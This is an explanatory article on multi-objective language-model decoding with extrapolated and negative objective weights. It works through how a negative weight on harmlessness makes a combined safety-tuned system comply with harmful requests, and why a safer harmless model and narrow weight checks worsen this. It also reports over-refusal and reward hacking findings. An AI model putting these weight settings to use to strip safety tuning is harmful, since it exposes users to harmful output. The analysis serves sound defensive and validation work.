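# Extrapolated and negative objective weights in multi-objective language model decoding

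## Objectives, weights and the usual limits on them

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced multi-objective decoding (MOD), a method for generating text from several language models at once. Developers first tune each model for a single quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Whoever runs the system then gives each quality a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. The weights normally lie between zero and one and add up to one. Some methods also work with extrapolated weights, where at least one weight is above one or below zero. A negative weight on harmlessness can make a safety-tuned model produce harmful text.

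### How a language model picks its next token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, if there were only three possible tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

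Each token's probability depends on all the logits, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, so raising one token's logit makes every other token less likely. A greedy decoder always chooses the most probable token. A sampling decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, so it sometimes chooses a less likely token. Either way, the system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the step until it chooses an end token.

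Developers can intervene in this procedure, which is called decoding. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes decoding algorithms that steer the text towards some attribute by changing the logits or the probabilities during generation. These algorithms leave the model's parameters, the numbers inside the neural network, unchanged. MOD works this way, so its objective weights can change from one request to the next.

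### Tuning a model for one objective

An objective is a quality on which a response receives a score, called the reward. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to tune a language model towards an objective. Developers first train the model on good example answers to produce the reference model. They then collect pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the better response the higher score. Finally, they adjust the language model's parameters so that its responses earn a high reward on average.

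The reward is only a stand-in for the quality, so "harmlessness" in a given system means whatever that system's reward model scores highly. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), models tuned with most of the weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a different harmlessness reward model penalised them.

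For this reason, developers maximise the reward minus a KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The penalty is zero when the tuned model behaves exactly like the reference model, and it grows as the tuned model gives high probability to responses that the reference model would rarely produce. A number called beta sets the penalty's strength. A larger beta keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model, which leaves it less room to increase the reward. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) says that the penalty preserves the model's command of language and discourages reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without the quality that the scores are meant to measure. Some tuning methods learn directly from the marked pairs without a separate reward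 model, but Shi and colleagues treat these as maximising an implicit reward under the same kind of penalty.

### Why developers combine models instead of retraining

People want different things from the same system. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) note in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* that a longer answer can be more helpful but less concise, and that a very cautious answer can be less useful. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict especially strongly. Lee and colleagues scored responses from a model tuned for neither objective, using a separate reward model for each. The two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order only 26% of the time, compared with about half the time for unrelated scores. The figure was almost the same on both datasets of user questions they tried.

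A developer could retrain the model for every balance of objectives a user might want. Lee and colleagues found that training a 7-billion-parameter model for eleven balances took eleven runs and about 102 hours on a single high-end chip. Tuning one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then averaging their parameters to reach the balances in between, took about 18.5 hours. This approach is called parameter merging, and its best-known form is rewarded soups. MOD also needs only one tuned model per objective, but it keeps the models separate and, for each token, adds their log-probabilities, each multiplied by its objective's weight. The models can therefore differ in size, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. However, generating text takes more computation because every model has to run for every token.

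Combined models do reduce training, but they are no longer the only way to do so. Lee and colleagues also trained a single model whose prompt specifies the desired balance, and the training took about 9 hours.

### Weights and the simplex

A weighted sum combines several rewards into one total by multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results. For example, helpfulness and harmlessness might have weights (0.7, 0.3), in that order. A user asks how to strip paint from an old window frame, and there are four possible answers. The scores below are invented for illustration.

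| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at (0.7, 0.3) | Total at (1, 0) | Total at (1.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 8 | 10 |
| Instructions with safety advice | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Refusal | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Instructions with a hazardous shortcut | 7 | 0 | 4.9 | 7 | 10.5 |

With weights of (0.7, 0.3), the answer with safety advice comes out just ahead. MOD uses the models' probabilities for each token instead of a table like this one, but its weights are meant to express the same trade-off.

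The simplex is the set of all weights that are zero or more and add up to one. For two objectives it is a line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and for three it is a triangle. At each corner, one objective has weight one and the others have zero. Lee and colleagues show how much a single model's answers can change between two corners. They asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed animals. With equal weights, it also told the user to check local laws and obtain a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

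When the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness must add up to one, raising the helpfulness weight to 1.5 sets the harmlessness weight to −0.5, and raising it to 3 sets the harmlessness weight to −2. A user who sets the helpfulness weight above one therefore gets a negative weight on harmlessness, even if they only wanted more helpfulness.

With three objectives whose weights add up to one, if one weight exceeds one, the other two must add up to less than zero, so at least one of them is negative. But a weight can also be negative when none exceeds one, as in (0.6, 0.6, −0.2). A check that looks only for weights above one would miss this case.

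### Why the simplex is the default

A weight is usually defined as the relative importance of its objective, as in *Meta-Aligner* (2026) and the work of Liu and colleagues. Under this definition, a weight of zero means that the objective has no importance, but it is unclear what a negative weight would mean. Liu and colleagues observe that users often struggle to choose weights, for instance when they ask for advice on a sensitive political topic, so they trained a small network to choose the weights for each prompt. The network is designed so that its output always lies on the simplex.

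This reading rests on an older assumption that people want every objective on the list. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) requires the weights in a weighted sum to be positive and to add up to one. Its example is a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the minerals' prices. A negative price would mean that the owner pays to get rid of a mineral. The survey's minimal condition is that more reward on an objective is better when all else is equal, and it remarks that violating this condition would require "a highly unnatural notion of reward".

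Positive weights also guarantee that a model with the highest possible weighted sum is Pareto optimal, a result that Lee and colleagues restate. Such a model cannot improve on one objective without losing on another, because any model that did at least as well on every objective and better on one would have a higher sum. In the table, the answer with the hazardous shortcut is worse than the plain instructions on both objectives, so no pair of positive weights can put it first.

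The guarantee weakens once a weight reaches zero. If the plain instructions were changed so that their harmlessness fell from 4 to 0, their total at (1, 0) would still be 8, because an objective with zero weight can get worse without lowering the sum. The KL penalty may prevent such a change in a real model by keeping it near its starting point, but the zero weight does not. Since (1, 0) is a corner of the simplex, even a system that strictly limits weights to the simplex will accept it.

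Even with positive weights, Pareto optimality sets no minimum for any objective. A model can be very harmful and still be Pareto-optimal, as long as making it safer would make it less helpful. No fixed set of weights can accurately express the preference of a user who wants the most helpful answer above a certain level of harmlessness. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that weighted sums cannot capture non-linear preferences like this one. Developers who want a minimum can build one in separately. For example, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a training method that maximises one main objective while enforcing lower bounds on the others, including safety. The simplex sets no such bounds. It encodes an assumption about what users want, and the researchers who adopted it were not designing a safety limit.

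The requirement that weights add up to one is mostly a convention, because doubling every weight doubles every answer's total and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the overall size of the weights matters, because doubling every weight has the same effect as halving beta.

What a weight's size means depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Swiss-Knife* that training fixes a reward model only up to rescaling, so scores from 0 to 100 may describe people's preferences as well as scores from 0 to 10. If the harmlessness scores in the table were ten times as large, the answer with safety advice would score 31.2 under the weights (0.7, 0.3) and the refusal would score 30.7, almost a tie. To address this, they put the scores of all candidate responses on a common scale before applying the weights. Without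 a step like this, a harmlessness weight of 0.3 in one system may be much stricter than 0.3 in another. A weight's sign is more dependable than its size because rescaling doesn't change it.

### What a negative weight means

With a negative weight, the total rises as the score on that objective falls. With weights of 1.5 on helpfulness and −0.5 on harmlessness, the answer with the hazardous shortcut scores 10.5 and the plain instructions score 10, even though the plain instructions are both more helpful and less harmful. The shortcut answer loses 1.5 for being one point less helpful but gains 2 for being four points less harmless. A weight of zero would only remove harmlessness from the total.

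Shi and colleagues first define their weights on the simplex. Later in the paper they allow negative weights, as long as the sum is still one, and interpret a negative weight as optimising for the reward with its sign reversed. When they gave harmlessness a negative weight, the output became more harmful.

However, wanting less of something is often reasonable. HelpSteer, a dataset of responses scored by people, includes a score for verbosity, and some users want short answers. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models towards higher verbosity and also towards lower verbosity. For lower verbosity they reversed a sign in the training formula, so they did not need a negative weight. The reversal raised the share of pairs in which verbosity and helpfulness favoured different responses from about 23% to about 77%.

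The same practice is common elsewhere. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, describe commuters choosing between a taxi and a train. Commuters want to minimise both cost and time, so the table lists a taxi ride that costs 20 and takes 10 minutes as −20 and −10. With the signs reversed, higher values are better for both objectives, and ordinary positive weights work.

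A weight of −0.5 on verbosity is arithmetically the same as a weight of 0.5 on brevity, but the two approaches differ in who decides what users can ask for. If a developer defines brevity as an objective, somebody has considered whether users may reasonably want it. A system that accepts any negative weight leaves that decision to whoever sets the weights, who can then also give harmlessness a negative weight.

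An operator who rejects every weight outside the simplex will refuse some harmless requests, such as the request for shorter answers, unless the developers have provided an objective for them. They will still accept (1, 0), which gives harmlessness zero weight. The practical question is therefore which weights a system should accept and what refusing the others achieves.

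## Calculating the output when a weight is negative or above one

Adding weighted log-probabilities, as MOD does, is the same as raising each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. Shi and colleagues derive this rule from the KL penalty used in training. The derivation also works for negative weights, as long as the weights add up to one.

### From rewards to a product of models

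When training maximises the reward minus a KL penalty, the best possible model has a simple form. For a given prompt, its probability for a response y is:

tuned(y) = reference(y) × exp(reward(y) / beta) / Z

Here exp(a) means e to the power a, and Z, which depends on the prompt but not the response, makes the probabilities add up to one. If beta is 0.5 and one response's reward is a point higher than another's, tuning multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by e², or about 7.4, compared with the reference model.

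Suppose developers tune a helpful model and a harmless model from the same reference model, with the same beta. MOD raises their probabilities to the powers w₁ and w₂ and multiplies them:

helpful(y)^w₁ × harmless(y)^w₂ = reference(y)^(w₁ + w₂) × exp((w₁ × helpfulness(y) + w₂ × harmlessness(y)) / beta) / (Z₁^w₁ × Z₂^w₂)

The Z terms are the same for every response, so they cancel when the scores are rescaled to add up to one. If w₁ and w₂ add up to one, the reference model's exponent is one. This leaves the reference model times exp(weighted reward / beta), which is the formula for a model tuned on the weighted sum of the two rewards. With perfectly tuned models, MOD therefore gives the same result as retraining on the weighted sum.

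None of these steps requires positive weights. Raising a probability to the power −1 means dividing by it, which works for any probability above zero, and softmax always gives probabilities above zero. Shi and colleagues state the formal result only for weights on the simplex, but their proof relies on a lemma that holds for any reward function, including "twice the helpfulness minus the harmlessness".

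Real training never quite reaches the best possible model for the intended reward. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, predict the result of training on a new reward by combining models tuned on other rewards. They point out that every tuned model is still the best possible model for some reward, which anyone can calculate by comparing its probabilities with the reference model's. The product combines these implicit rewards, which may differ from the ones the developers intended. A negative weight on the harmless model therefore reverses everything that its tuning changed, including side effects. If tuning for harmlessness also made answers shorter, a negative weight will make them longer.

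*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the product in terms of KL divergence. When the weights are non-negative and add up to one, the product is the probability distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to the individual models, so it is a compromise between them. The same algebra holds when some weights are negative, as long as they all add up to one. With weights of (2, −1), the divergence from the harmless model is subtracted, so the product moves towards the helpful model and away from the harmless one.

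A decoder can add logits instead of log-probabilities. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) shows that the two differ only by a constant that is the same for every next token, so the constant does not affect the final probabilities. The paper's method starts with one model's logits and adds alpha times the difference between the logits of two others. The three models then have exponents of 1, alpha and −alpha, which add up to one. Subtracting a model's logits therefore gives that model a negative weight.

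### How far the reference model holds the output back

The reference model's probabilities are still a factor in the product. In the earlier example about stripping paint, the answer with the hazardous shortcut scored half a point more than the plain instructions at weights of (1.5, −0.5). If the reference model assigns both answers the same probability and beta is 1, this difference makes the shortcut answer e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as likely as the plain instructions. If the reference model assigns the shortcut answer a probability 100 times lower, the plain instructions remain far more likely.

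Larger weights can overcome the reference model's effect, which stays fixed while the effect of the rewards grows with the weights. At weights of (3, −2), the shortcut answer scores 21 and the plain instructions score 16. The difference of 5 multiplies the probability of the shortcut answer relative to the plain instructions by e⁵, or about 148, which is enough to make it the more likely output.

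### When the weights do not add up to one

If the weights don't sum to one, the plain product no longer contains the reference model exactly once. Hamidieh and colleagues give the general formula, which multiplies the product by the reference model raised to the power of one minus the sum of the weights. This extra term disappears when the weights sum to one, so MOD's shorter formula omits it.

For example, suppose a reply is a single choice between complying with a harmful request and refusing it. The reference model complies with probability 0.10, the helpful model with 0.30 and the harmless model with 0.01. With weights of (1, 1), the general formula gives a 3.75% chance of complying. The plain product gives 0.43%, because it double-counts the reference model's tendency to refuse.

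At (1, −1) the weights sum to zero, so the reference model drops out of the plain product. A token's score is then its probability under the helpful model divided by its probability under the harmless one. A nonsensical token scores 1 if both models give it the same tiny probability. A sensible token scores 30 if the helpful model gives it 30 times the probability that the harmless model does. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, where nearly all the others score about 1, the sensible token's probability is only about 0.1%, so the output would be gibberish.

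Some systems might accept any weights and divide them by their sum. This turns (1, −0.5) into (2, −1), which doubles the negative weight the user gave harmlessness. It turns (0.5, −1) into (−1, 2), which gives harmlessness a large positive weight although the user asked for a negative one. A check on the weights therefore has to test the values that the decoder finally uses.

### A worked example

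Consider again one harmful request. The helpful model complies with probability 0.30 and the harmless model with probability 0.01. Assume that the models differ only in how often they comply, so they have the same distribution over answers when they comply and the same distribution over refusals when they refuse.

Under this assumption, MOD combines the models' log-odds of complying, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of complying to the probability of refusing. They are about −0.85 for the helpful model and −4.60 for the harmless one. For any weights that add up to one, the combined log-odds are the sum of each model's log-odds multiplied by its weight, and this total can be converted back into a probability. At (2, −1), the total is 2 × (−0.85) + (−1) × (−4.60) = 2.90, which gives a 94.8% probability of complying.

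The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a safer harmless model, which complies with probability 0.001.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Log-odds, harmless model at 0.01 | Chance of complying, harmless model at 0.01 | Chance of complying, harmless model at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −4.60 | 1% | 0.1% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −2.72 | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| (1, 0) | −0.85 | 30% | 30% |
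| (1.5, −0.5) | 1.03 | 73.6% | 89.9% |
| (2, −1) | 2.90 | 94.8% | 99.5% |
| (3, −2) | 6.65 | 99.9% | 99.999% |

When the weights are nonnegative and sum to one (the simplex), the combined probability always lies between the two models' probabilities. Outside the simplex, the combination can comply far more often than either model. At weights (2, −1), it complies with a request that the helpful model refuses 70% of the time.

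The change is gradual for a sampling decoder but abrupt for a greedy decoder if the reply depends on a single token. The greedy decoder refuses every time until the harmlessness weight falls to about −0.23, where the chance of complying passes 50%, and then complies every time. A test at (1, 0) would show no compliance, even though a small further change in the weights would reverse the result.

### Why a safer model makes the reversal stronger

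The safer harmless model improves ordinary mixtures, lowering the chance of complying at (0.5, 0.5) from 6.2% to 2.0%. At (2, −1), however, it raises the chance from 94.8% to 99.5%, because MOD divides by the harmless model's probability of complying, which is now smaller.

The effect of changing the weights depends on how far apart the two models are. The helpful model's odds of complying are about 42 times the harmless model's, so raising the helpfulness weight by one and lowering the harmlessness weight by one multiplies the decoder's odds of complying by about 42. With the safer harmless model, the factor is 428, and a greedy decoder starts to comply closer to the simplex, at a harmlessness weight of −0.14 instead of −0.23.

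Making both models safer reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the helpful model complies with probability 0.01 and the harmless model with probability 0.001, neither seems dangerous when tested alone. With weights (2, −1), the combination complies 9.25% of the time, and with (3, −2), about 51% of the time. If the two models complied equally often, the combination would comply at that same rate for any weights that add up to one. If the harmless model complied more often than the helpful one, a negative weight on it would make the output safer.

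Improving the harmless model may therefore make a system more dangerous if the system accepts negative weights. Safety tests on the individual models, or on mixtures whose weights are nonnegative and sum to one, would show only the improvement.

### How errors grow outside the simplex

These calculations treat each model as perfectly tuned. If each log-probability can differ from its ideal value by up to L, the weighted sum of log-probabilities can be wrong by up to L times the sum of the weights' absolute values. MOD multiplies each model's error by its weight, and errors in opposite directions can add up when the weights have opposite signs.

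| Weights | Sum of absolute values | Largest error factor in the product if L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any on the simplex | 1 | 1.6 |
| (2, −1) | 3 | 4.5 |
| (5, −4) | 9 | 90 |

The last row is the most extreme setting that Shi and colleagues tested. The factors apply to the product before the decoder rescales it to sum to one, and rescaling can at most double the error in the log-probability. L also refers to a whole response, so an error of 0.01 per token could add up to 2 over 200 tokens.

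The table shows the worst case. Errors grow only if they differ between the models. If both models have the same error, perhaps inherited from the reference model, the result has only that error for any weights that add up to one. At (2, −1), for example, twice the error minus the error leaves the error.

Such errors are likely to be large for tokens that the harmless model almost never produces. When that model runs alone, it makes no visible difference whether a token's probability is one in a million or one in a billion, but with a weight of −1, the difference changes the token's score by a factor of 1,000. Suppose the helpful model gives an odd token a probability of 0.001 and the harmless model gives it 0.00000001. At (2, −1), the token scores 100. A sensible token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 scores about 0.5, so the decoder chooses a token that neither model would normally choose.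 This cannot happen on the simplex, where a token's score never exceeds the larger of its two probabilities.

### Does the published guarantee cover negative weights?

In Theorem 4, Shi and colleagues prove a bound on how much imperfect models can harm the result. The KL divergence of the actual mixture from the mixture that perfectly tuned models would produce is at most 2 × exp(C) × L, where C limits how far the reference model may be from each tuned model and from each ideal one. The theorem's statement does not require positive weights.

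The proof in the appendix requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. One step assumes that a weighted average of divergences cannot exceed the largest of them, but with weights of (2, −1), the weighted sum can be twice the largest divergence. Another step uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, under which a weighted product of numbers cannot exceed their weighted average. This also fails with weights of (2, −1) for the probabilities 0.30 and 0.01, since the product is 0.30² / 0.01 = 9 and the average is 2 × 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.59.

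A small example shows that the bound itself can fail, not just its proof. Suppose two ideal models and the reference model would all comply with a request half the time. After imperfect training, the actual helpful model complies 60% of the time and the actual harmless model 40%. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the errors cancel and the mixture complies half the time, as the ideal mixture would. With weights of (5, −4), it complies 97.5% of the time. Its divergence from the ideal mixture is then about 0.57, but the theorem's formula gives a bound of only 0.46.

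A developer who wants to rely on Theorem 4 must therefore keep the weights on the simplex. Even then, the theorem only guarantees that the output is close to what the weights specify, so an accurate mixture will produce harmful text if the weights specify it.

### Mixing whole responses and mixing token by token

The derivation concerns the probabilities of complete responses, but a decoder chooses one token at a time. MOD applies the same product to each next token and rescales the scores at every step. Hamidieh and colleagues do the same and note that this does not generally give the same probabilities as applying the product to whole responses. Calculating the whole-response probabilities exactly would require adding up the scores of every possible response.

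The difference arises because a token-by-token decoder chooses each token without accounting for the tokens that could follow. Suppose both models begin with a cooperative phrase half the time and with a refusal the other half. After the cooperative phrase, the helpful model complies 60% of the time and the harmless model 2%. Overall, the helpful model complies 30% of the time and the harmless model 1%, as in the worked example.

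| Weights | Chance of complying, whole responses | Chance of complying, token by token |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| (2, −1) | 93.9% | 49.6% |

With weights (2, −1), the product for whole responses strongly favours the cooperative opening because that opening leads to the answer on which the models differ most. The token-by-token decoder chooses this opening only half the time, since the models give it the same probability. For weights on the simplex, the two methods give almost the same result.

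Token-by-token decoding can also be less safe than using the product for whole responses. Suppose the models differ in their first token, which determines whether the response complies. The harmless model uses one stock phrase for 97.5% of its refusals and another for the rest, while the helpful model uses the two equally often. At (2, −1), the product for whole responses greatly increases the chance of the rarer refusal, so the mixture complies only 64% of the time. The token-by-token decoder chooses whether to comply before it reaches the wording of the refusal, and complies 94.8% of the time. A compliance rate calculated from the models' overall rates is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the system's actual rate.

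Chan and colleagues compared multiplying probabilities token by token with multiplying the probabilities of whole completions. They gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, one prompt about a favourite physicist and another about a favourite author, and multiplied the resulting probabilities to find people who were both. They then compared the scores of 200 completions with those from a single prompt that asked for a physicist and author. The whole-completion scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the single-prompt scores, while the token-by-token scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Token-by-token multiplication favoured bland phrases such as "a great guy" because their first words suited both prompts.

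Their solution keeps many partial texts at once and repeatedly drops those that do badly under the combined models. As the number of texts grows, the result approaches the product for whole responses. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing token by token may reduce quality, but their decoder does not make this correction.

Negative weights can also leave the product for whole responses without valid probabilities, because the scores of all possible responses can add up to infinity. On the simplex, the total never exceeds one. For example, suppose that after each token the helpful model stops with probability 1% and the harmless model with probability 4%, so their responses average 100 and 25 tokens. At (2, −1), each additional token multiplies a response's score by about 1.02, so the total is infinite. A token-by-token decoder still works, but its responses average about 410 tokens.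 Limiting the length keeps the total finite, but the product then favours responses that reach the limit.

Despite these problems, the shortcut can predict the results of training quite well. Hamidieh and colleagues tuned small models for correct answers to mathematics problems and for response length. They combined the models token by token, adjusted the overall strength of the mixture, and compared its output with that of models trained directly on both rewards. Accuracy differed by at most 1.3 percentage points and average length by at most 15 tokens.

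The training method made a large difference in another test, which combined models tuned on simple measures of text, such as readability. When the models had learned from their own responses during training, the combination was closer than the reference model to the directly trained model in all 32 cases. When they had learned from a fixed set of marked pairs, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), it was closer in only 13 of 32, although the combinations still earned similar rewards. Shi and colleagues used DPO and its variants for their safety models. The weights in the 32 combinations ranged from one dominant reward to equal shares, so the results give little evidence of how accurate the shortcut is with negative weights.

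### Why other training penalties can give negative "probabilities"

The usual KL penalty, which specialists call reverse KL, is only one way to keep a tuned model close to its reference model. Shi and colleagues also derive MOD formulas for other measures of distance. One is forward KL, which swaps the roles of the two models in the calculation. Their decoding formula for forward KL gives each response a score of:

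1 / (w₁ / helpful(y) + w₂ / harmless(y))

This is a weighted harmonic mean. With positive weights, the score is always positive. At (2, −1), with the probabilities from the worked example, complying scores 1 / (2/0.30 − 1/0.01), or about −0.011, and refusing scores about 0.54. Probabilities can't be negative, so the decoder cannot validly sample from these scores. A greedy decoder would refuse, since refusing scores higher, even though the weights are meant to favor complying.

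The error occurs because the decoding version leaves out Z, a number in the exact formula that is large enough to keep every score positive. A valid Z exists for any weights if the number of possible responses is finite, but calculating it would require every possible response. If the reference model complies 10% of the time, the exact formula for forward KL gives a 92% chance of complying at weights (2, −1). Reverse KL avoids the problem because its Z only multiplies the scores, so leaving it out cannot change their signs.

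The alpha-divergences are a family of distance measures set by a number, alpha. Their decoding formula divides each weight by its model's probability raised to the power alpha, adds the results, and raises the sum to the power −1/alpha. In the worked example at (2, −1), the sum for complying is negative at both of the alpha values that Shi and colleagues tested. When alpha is 0.3, raising this negative sum to a fractional power does not give a real number. When alpha is 0.5, the final power is −2, which makes the result positive, and the formula gives a 4.5% chance of complying. This figure is meaningless, but a check for negative scores would miss it because it looks like an ordinary probability.

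Chan and colleagues prove that formulas of this kind give the best compromise between several models, but their theorem requires every weight to be positive.

The code that Shi and colleagues printed fails even earlier. For forward KL and the alpha-divergences, it takes the logarithm of each weight, skipping weights of zero but not negative ones, whose logarithm is undefined. NumPy returns "not a number" for a negative weight, which makes every token's score unusable, even for tokens where the formula would give a positive number.

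The same code accepts negative weights for reverse KL and for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance. The Jensen–Shannon formula can give negative scores, and the code replaces it with the reverse KL formula to avoid numerical problems. A negative weight that causes an error under one setting may therefore be accepted under another.

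## Finding out which methods accept weights outside the usual range

A weight of −0.5 can reverse an objective in one system and cause an error in another, depending on how the system uses the weight. MOD uses it as an exponent on a model's probabilities, while other systems may use it as an input to a neural network or a cap on an objective's influence.

If a user enters the weight, the operator can check it before the model generates any text. Some systems instead infer the weights from a user's past choices, so the operator has to check the fitted values.

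The range that researchers declare for their weights doesn't always match the range their methods accept. Most declare the simplex, but many of their formulas give a result for any number. A system that uses such a formula will accept a negative weight unless its developers add a check.

### Adding and subtracting log-probabilities

When a method adds logits or log-probabilities, each weight is a coefficient in a sum, and the sum is defined for any real number. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, use this to build text generators from formulas whose coefficients can be any real numbers. A positive coefficient steers the text towards an attribute, and a negative one steers it away. For a childlike fairy tale, they take a model instructed to write like a child and subtract 0.6 times the same model instructed to write like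 an adult.

The method divides the coefficients by their sum, which can magnify them or reverse their signs. In the fairy-tale formula the sum is 0.4, so 1 and −0.6 become 2.5 and −1.5. Dekoninck and colleagues derive their formula by minimising a weighted sum of KL divergences. This formula no longer gives the minimum when the sum of the coefficients is negative.

They mostly use subtraction to make text safer. In one experiment, language models replied to 2,000 toxic messages from an online forum, and an automatic scorer rated the replies for toxicity. Replies from the unmodified 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 0.288. Subtracting 0.6 times a toxic version of the same model reduced the average to 0.208. The same subtraction made text from another model, Pythia, less fluent. The text's perplexity, which is higher when the unmodified model gives the text a lower probability, rose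 from 22.9 to 32.4.

A more selective formula avoided this damage. It subtracts only where the toxic version gives a token a higher probability than the ordinary model does. With a coefficient of −0.96, it reduced Llama 2's toxicity score to 0.201 and kept Pythia's perplexity at 22.9. After the division, this coefficient gives weights of 25 and −24 on the affected tokens. Weights of that size could normally promote odd tokens that neither model would choose, but under this formula a token's score can only fall.

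DExperts, a 2021 method, also subtracts an undesirable model. Like the method for reducing look-ahead bias, it has three weights: 1 on the main model, alpha on an "expert" tuned on non-toxic text, and −alpha on an "anti-expert" tuned on toxic text. Dekoninck and colleagues say their notation can express this approach.

In these examples the negative weight applies to a toxic model, so it makes the output safer. A rule against all negative weights would block this use but still allow a positive weight on the toxic model, which is the dangerous choice. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas could increase toxicity and might get around a model's built-in safety filters. An operator therefore has to know what each model does before judging whether a positive or negative weight on it is safe.

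Extrapolation can also strengthen a harmless attribute more than instructions do. In another test, Dekoninck and colleagues gradually increased the weight on sports in a formula that also contained a general helpful model. Sports content rose sharply only after the relative weight on sports passed one, when the separate term for the helpful model had a negative coefficient. It then exceeded the level they had reached by instructing the model to write about sports.

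### A method that extrapolates by design

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, adapt text to a user's style and interests with weights that are almost always outside the simplex. They first look for attention heads, small components of the network, that carry information about the user. To find them, they switch off one head at a time and measure how much less probable the user's real text becomes. During generation, they run the model once with the most important heads on and once with them suppressed. The two runs produce personalised and generic logits, which the method combines:

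(1 + gamma) × personalised logits − gamma × generic logits

Gamma is zero or more, and a gamma of zero gives the ordinary model. Any higher value puts one weight above one and the other below zero, so a gamma of 0.5 gives weights of (1.5, −0.5). Restricting these weights to the simplex would force gamma to zero, leaving only the ordinary model.

This kind of extrapolation is less directly dangerous than a negative weight on harmlessness, because the method subtracts the same model without some of its heads. If the model is equally likely to refuse a harmful request with and without those heads, the subtraction leaves that likelihood unchanged. The danger arises if suppressing the heads changes how often the model refuses, which developers can measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may amplify biases in a user's profile, or exaggerate narrow habits when the profile is incomplete.

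The benefits varied by task when Zhang and colleagues tested the method on LaMP, a collection of personalised writing and prediction tasks. With two of the three language models, it generated news headlines that matched the users' real ones better than those from three rival methods. For the titles of scholarly articles, it came last with all three models. The rival methods also contrast two sets of logits, so these results do not show whether extrapolation is better than ordinary decoding.

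### Guiding a frozen model with separate rewards

MOD needs a tuned copy of the full model for every objective. A cheaper approach leaves the main model unchanged, or "frozen", and guides it with reward models that can be much smaller. These reward models are themselves language models, and the log-probability that they give each token serves as its reward. One such method, GenARM, trains a separate reward model for each objective. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, restate its rule, which for two objectives gives a response y the score:

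frozen(y) × helpful(y)^(w₁ / beta) × harmless(y)^(w₂ / beta)

The paper defines the weights on the simplex, but the formula works for any real numbers. The weights don't have to add up to one, because the frozen model always has an exponent of one. With weights of (1, −1), which sum to zero, the reference model cancels out of MOD and the output is gibberish, whereas this formula keeps the frozen model in the product.

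A negative weight on harmlessness still reverses that objective. Suppose the frozen model would comply with a harmful request 10% of the time, and the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models give compliance probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01. If the reply is a single choice between complying and refusing, and beta is 1, the system complies 0.7% of the time with a weight of 0.5 on each objective, and 67% of the time with weights of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness.

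Lowering beta has the same effect as enlarging every weight, so an operator who limits the weights but lets users choose beta has not limited how strongly they can steer the model. Using a small reward model does little to limit it either, since Lin and colleagues guided a 65-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also guides a frozen model with token-level rewards, but its calculation does not allow for negative weights. It treats the objectives as players in a game, competing to influence the model. For every candidate token, each player chooses an incentive between zero and the objective's weight times its reward. The system adds up the incentives and adjusts the frozen model's probabilities accordingly.

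The user's weights must be zero or more, but they don't have to add up to one. If harmlessness had a weight of −0.5 and a token had a harmlessness reward of 2, the incentive would have to be at least zero and at most −1. This is impossible, so the game would have no solution, and developers have to decide how the software should handle such a weight.

A user can still give harmlessness a weight of zero, which forces its incentive to zero, or give helpfulness a weight of 100.

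Chen and colleagues describe MOD as combining models in parameter space, but it adds the models' log-probabilities. Anyone classifying a system should therefore check its formula and code rather than rely on another paper's summary.

### Networks that take the weights as input

GenARM runs a separate reward model for every objective. Lin and colleagues replace these with PARM, a single reward model that takes the weights as an input. A small layer converts the weights into numbers that adjust the reward model's parameters. Lin and colleagues define the weights only on the simplex, but the layer would accept (2, −1) without an error.

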